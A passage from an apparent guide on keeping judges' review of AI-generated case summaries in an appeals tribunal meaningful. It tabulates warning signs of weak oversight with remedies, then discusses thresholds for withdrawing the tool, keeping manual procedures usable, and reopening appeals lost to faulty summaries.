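| Skill | The catch rate falls, or judges do worse without the tool than before it arrived | Schedule appeals without AI, and show judges the errors they missed |
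| Authority | Staff face discipline for disagreeing, or only disagreement needs a written reason | Drop any target for agreement, and require reasons either way |
| Discrimination between right and wrong outputs | False overrides cancel out the corrections | Review only the outputs most likely to be wrong |
| Independence | Agreement with the software jumps when judges can see its recommendation, without better results | Show the recommendation later, or remove it |
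| Someone to answer for errors | Judge, tribunal and supplier each blame another | Assign each decision in the contract, and correct the ruling first |

Sometimes the remedies won't work, so the tribunal should write down in advance how long it will keep trying. For example, it could write, "If judges still catch fewer than half of the planted omissions after two rounds of changes, we will turn off the summaries." The tribunal should compare this threshold, like any other, with how much judges overlook when they read the files themselves.

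If the software gets filing dates right 99% of the time and the clerk's review adds errors, another option may be for the tribunal to stop the review, tell appellants that software calculated the date, and give them an easy way to challenge it. This is better than keeping a meaningless signature, if the law allows it. The tribunal can't do this for the roofer's entitlement if the law requires a judge to decide that.

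Withdrawing the tool is a real option only if the tribunal can still work without it. If the tribunal has cut its staff to match the software's speed, and its newer judges have never prepared an appeal from a full file, it will find reasons to keep using summaries it knows are faulty. The appeals that judges handle without AI therefore also keep the old procedure usable.

Turning off the tool protects only future appellants. If the summaries have been dropping phrases like "on good days" since March, some people have already lost appeals because of it, and most of them don't know. The tribunal should keep a copy of every summary a judge sees, so it can find those appeals and offer the people who lost them a new hearing.
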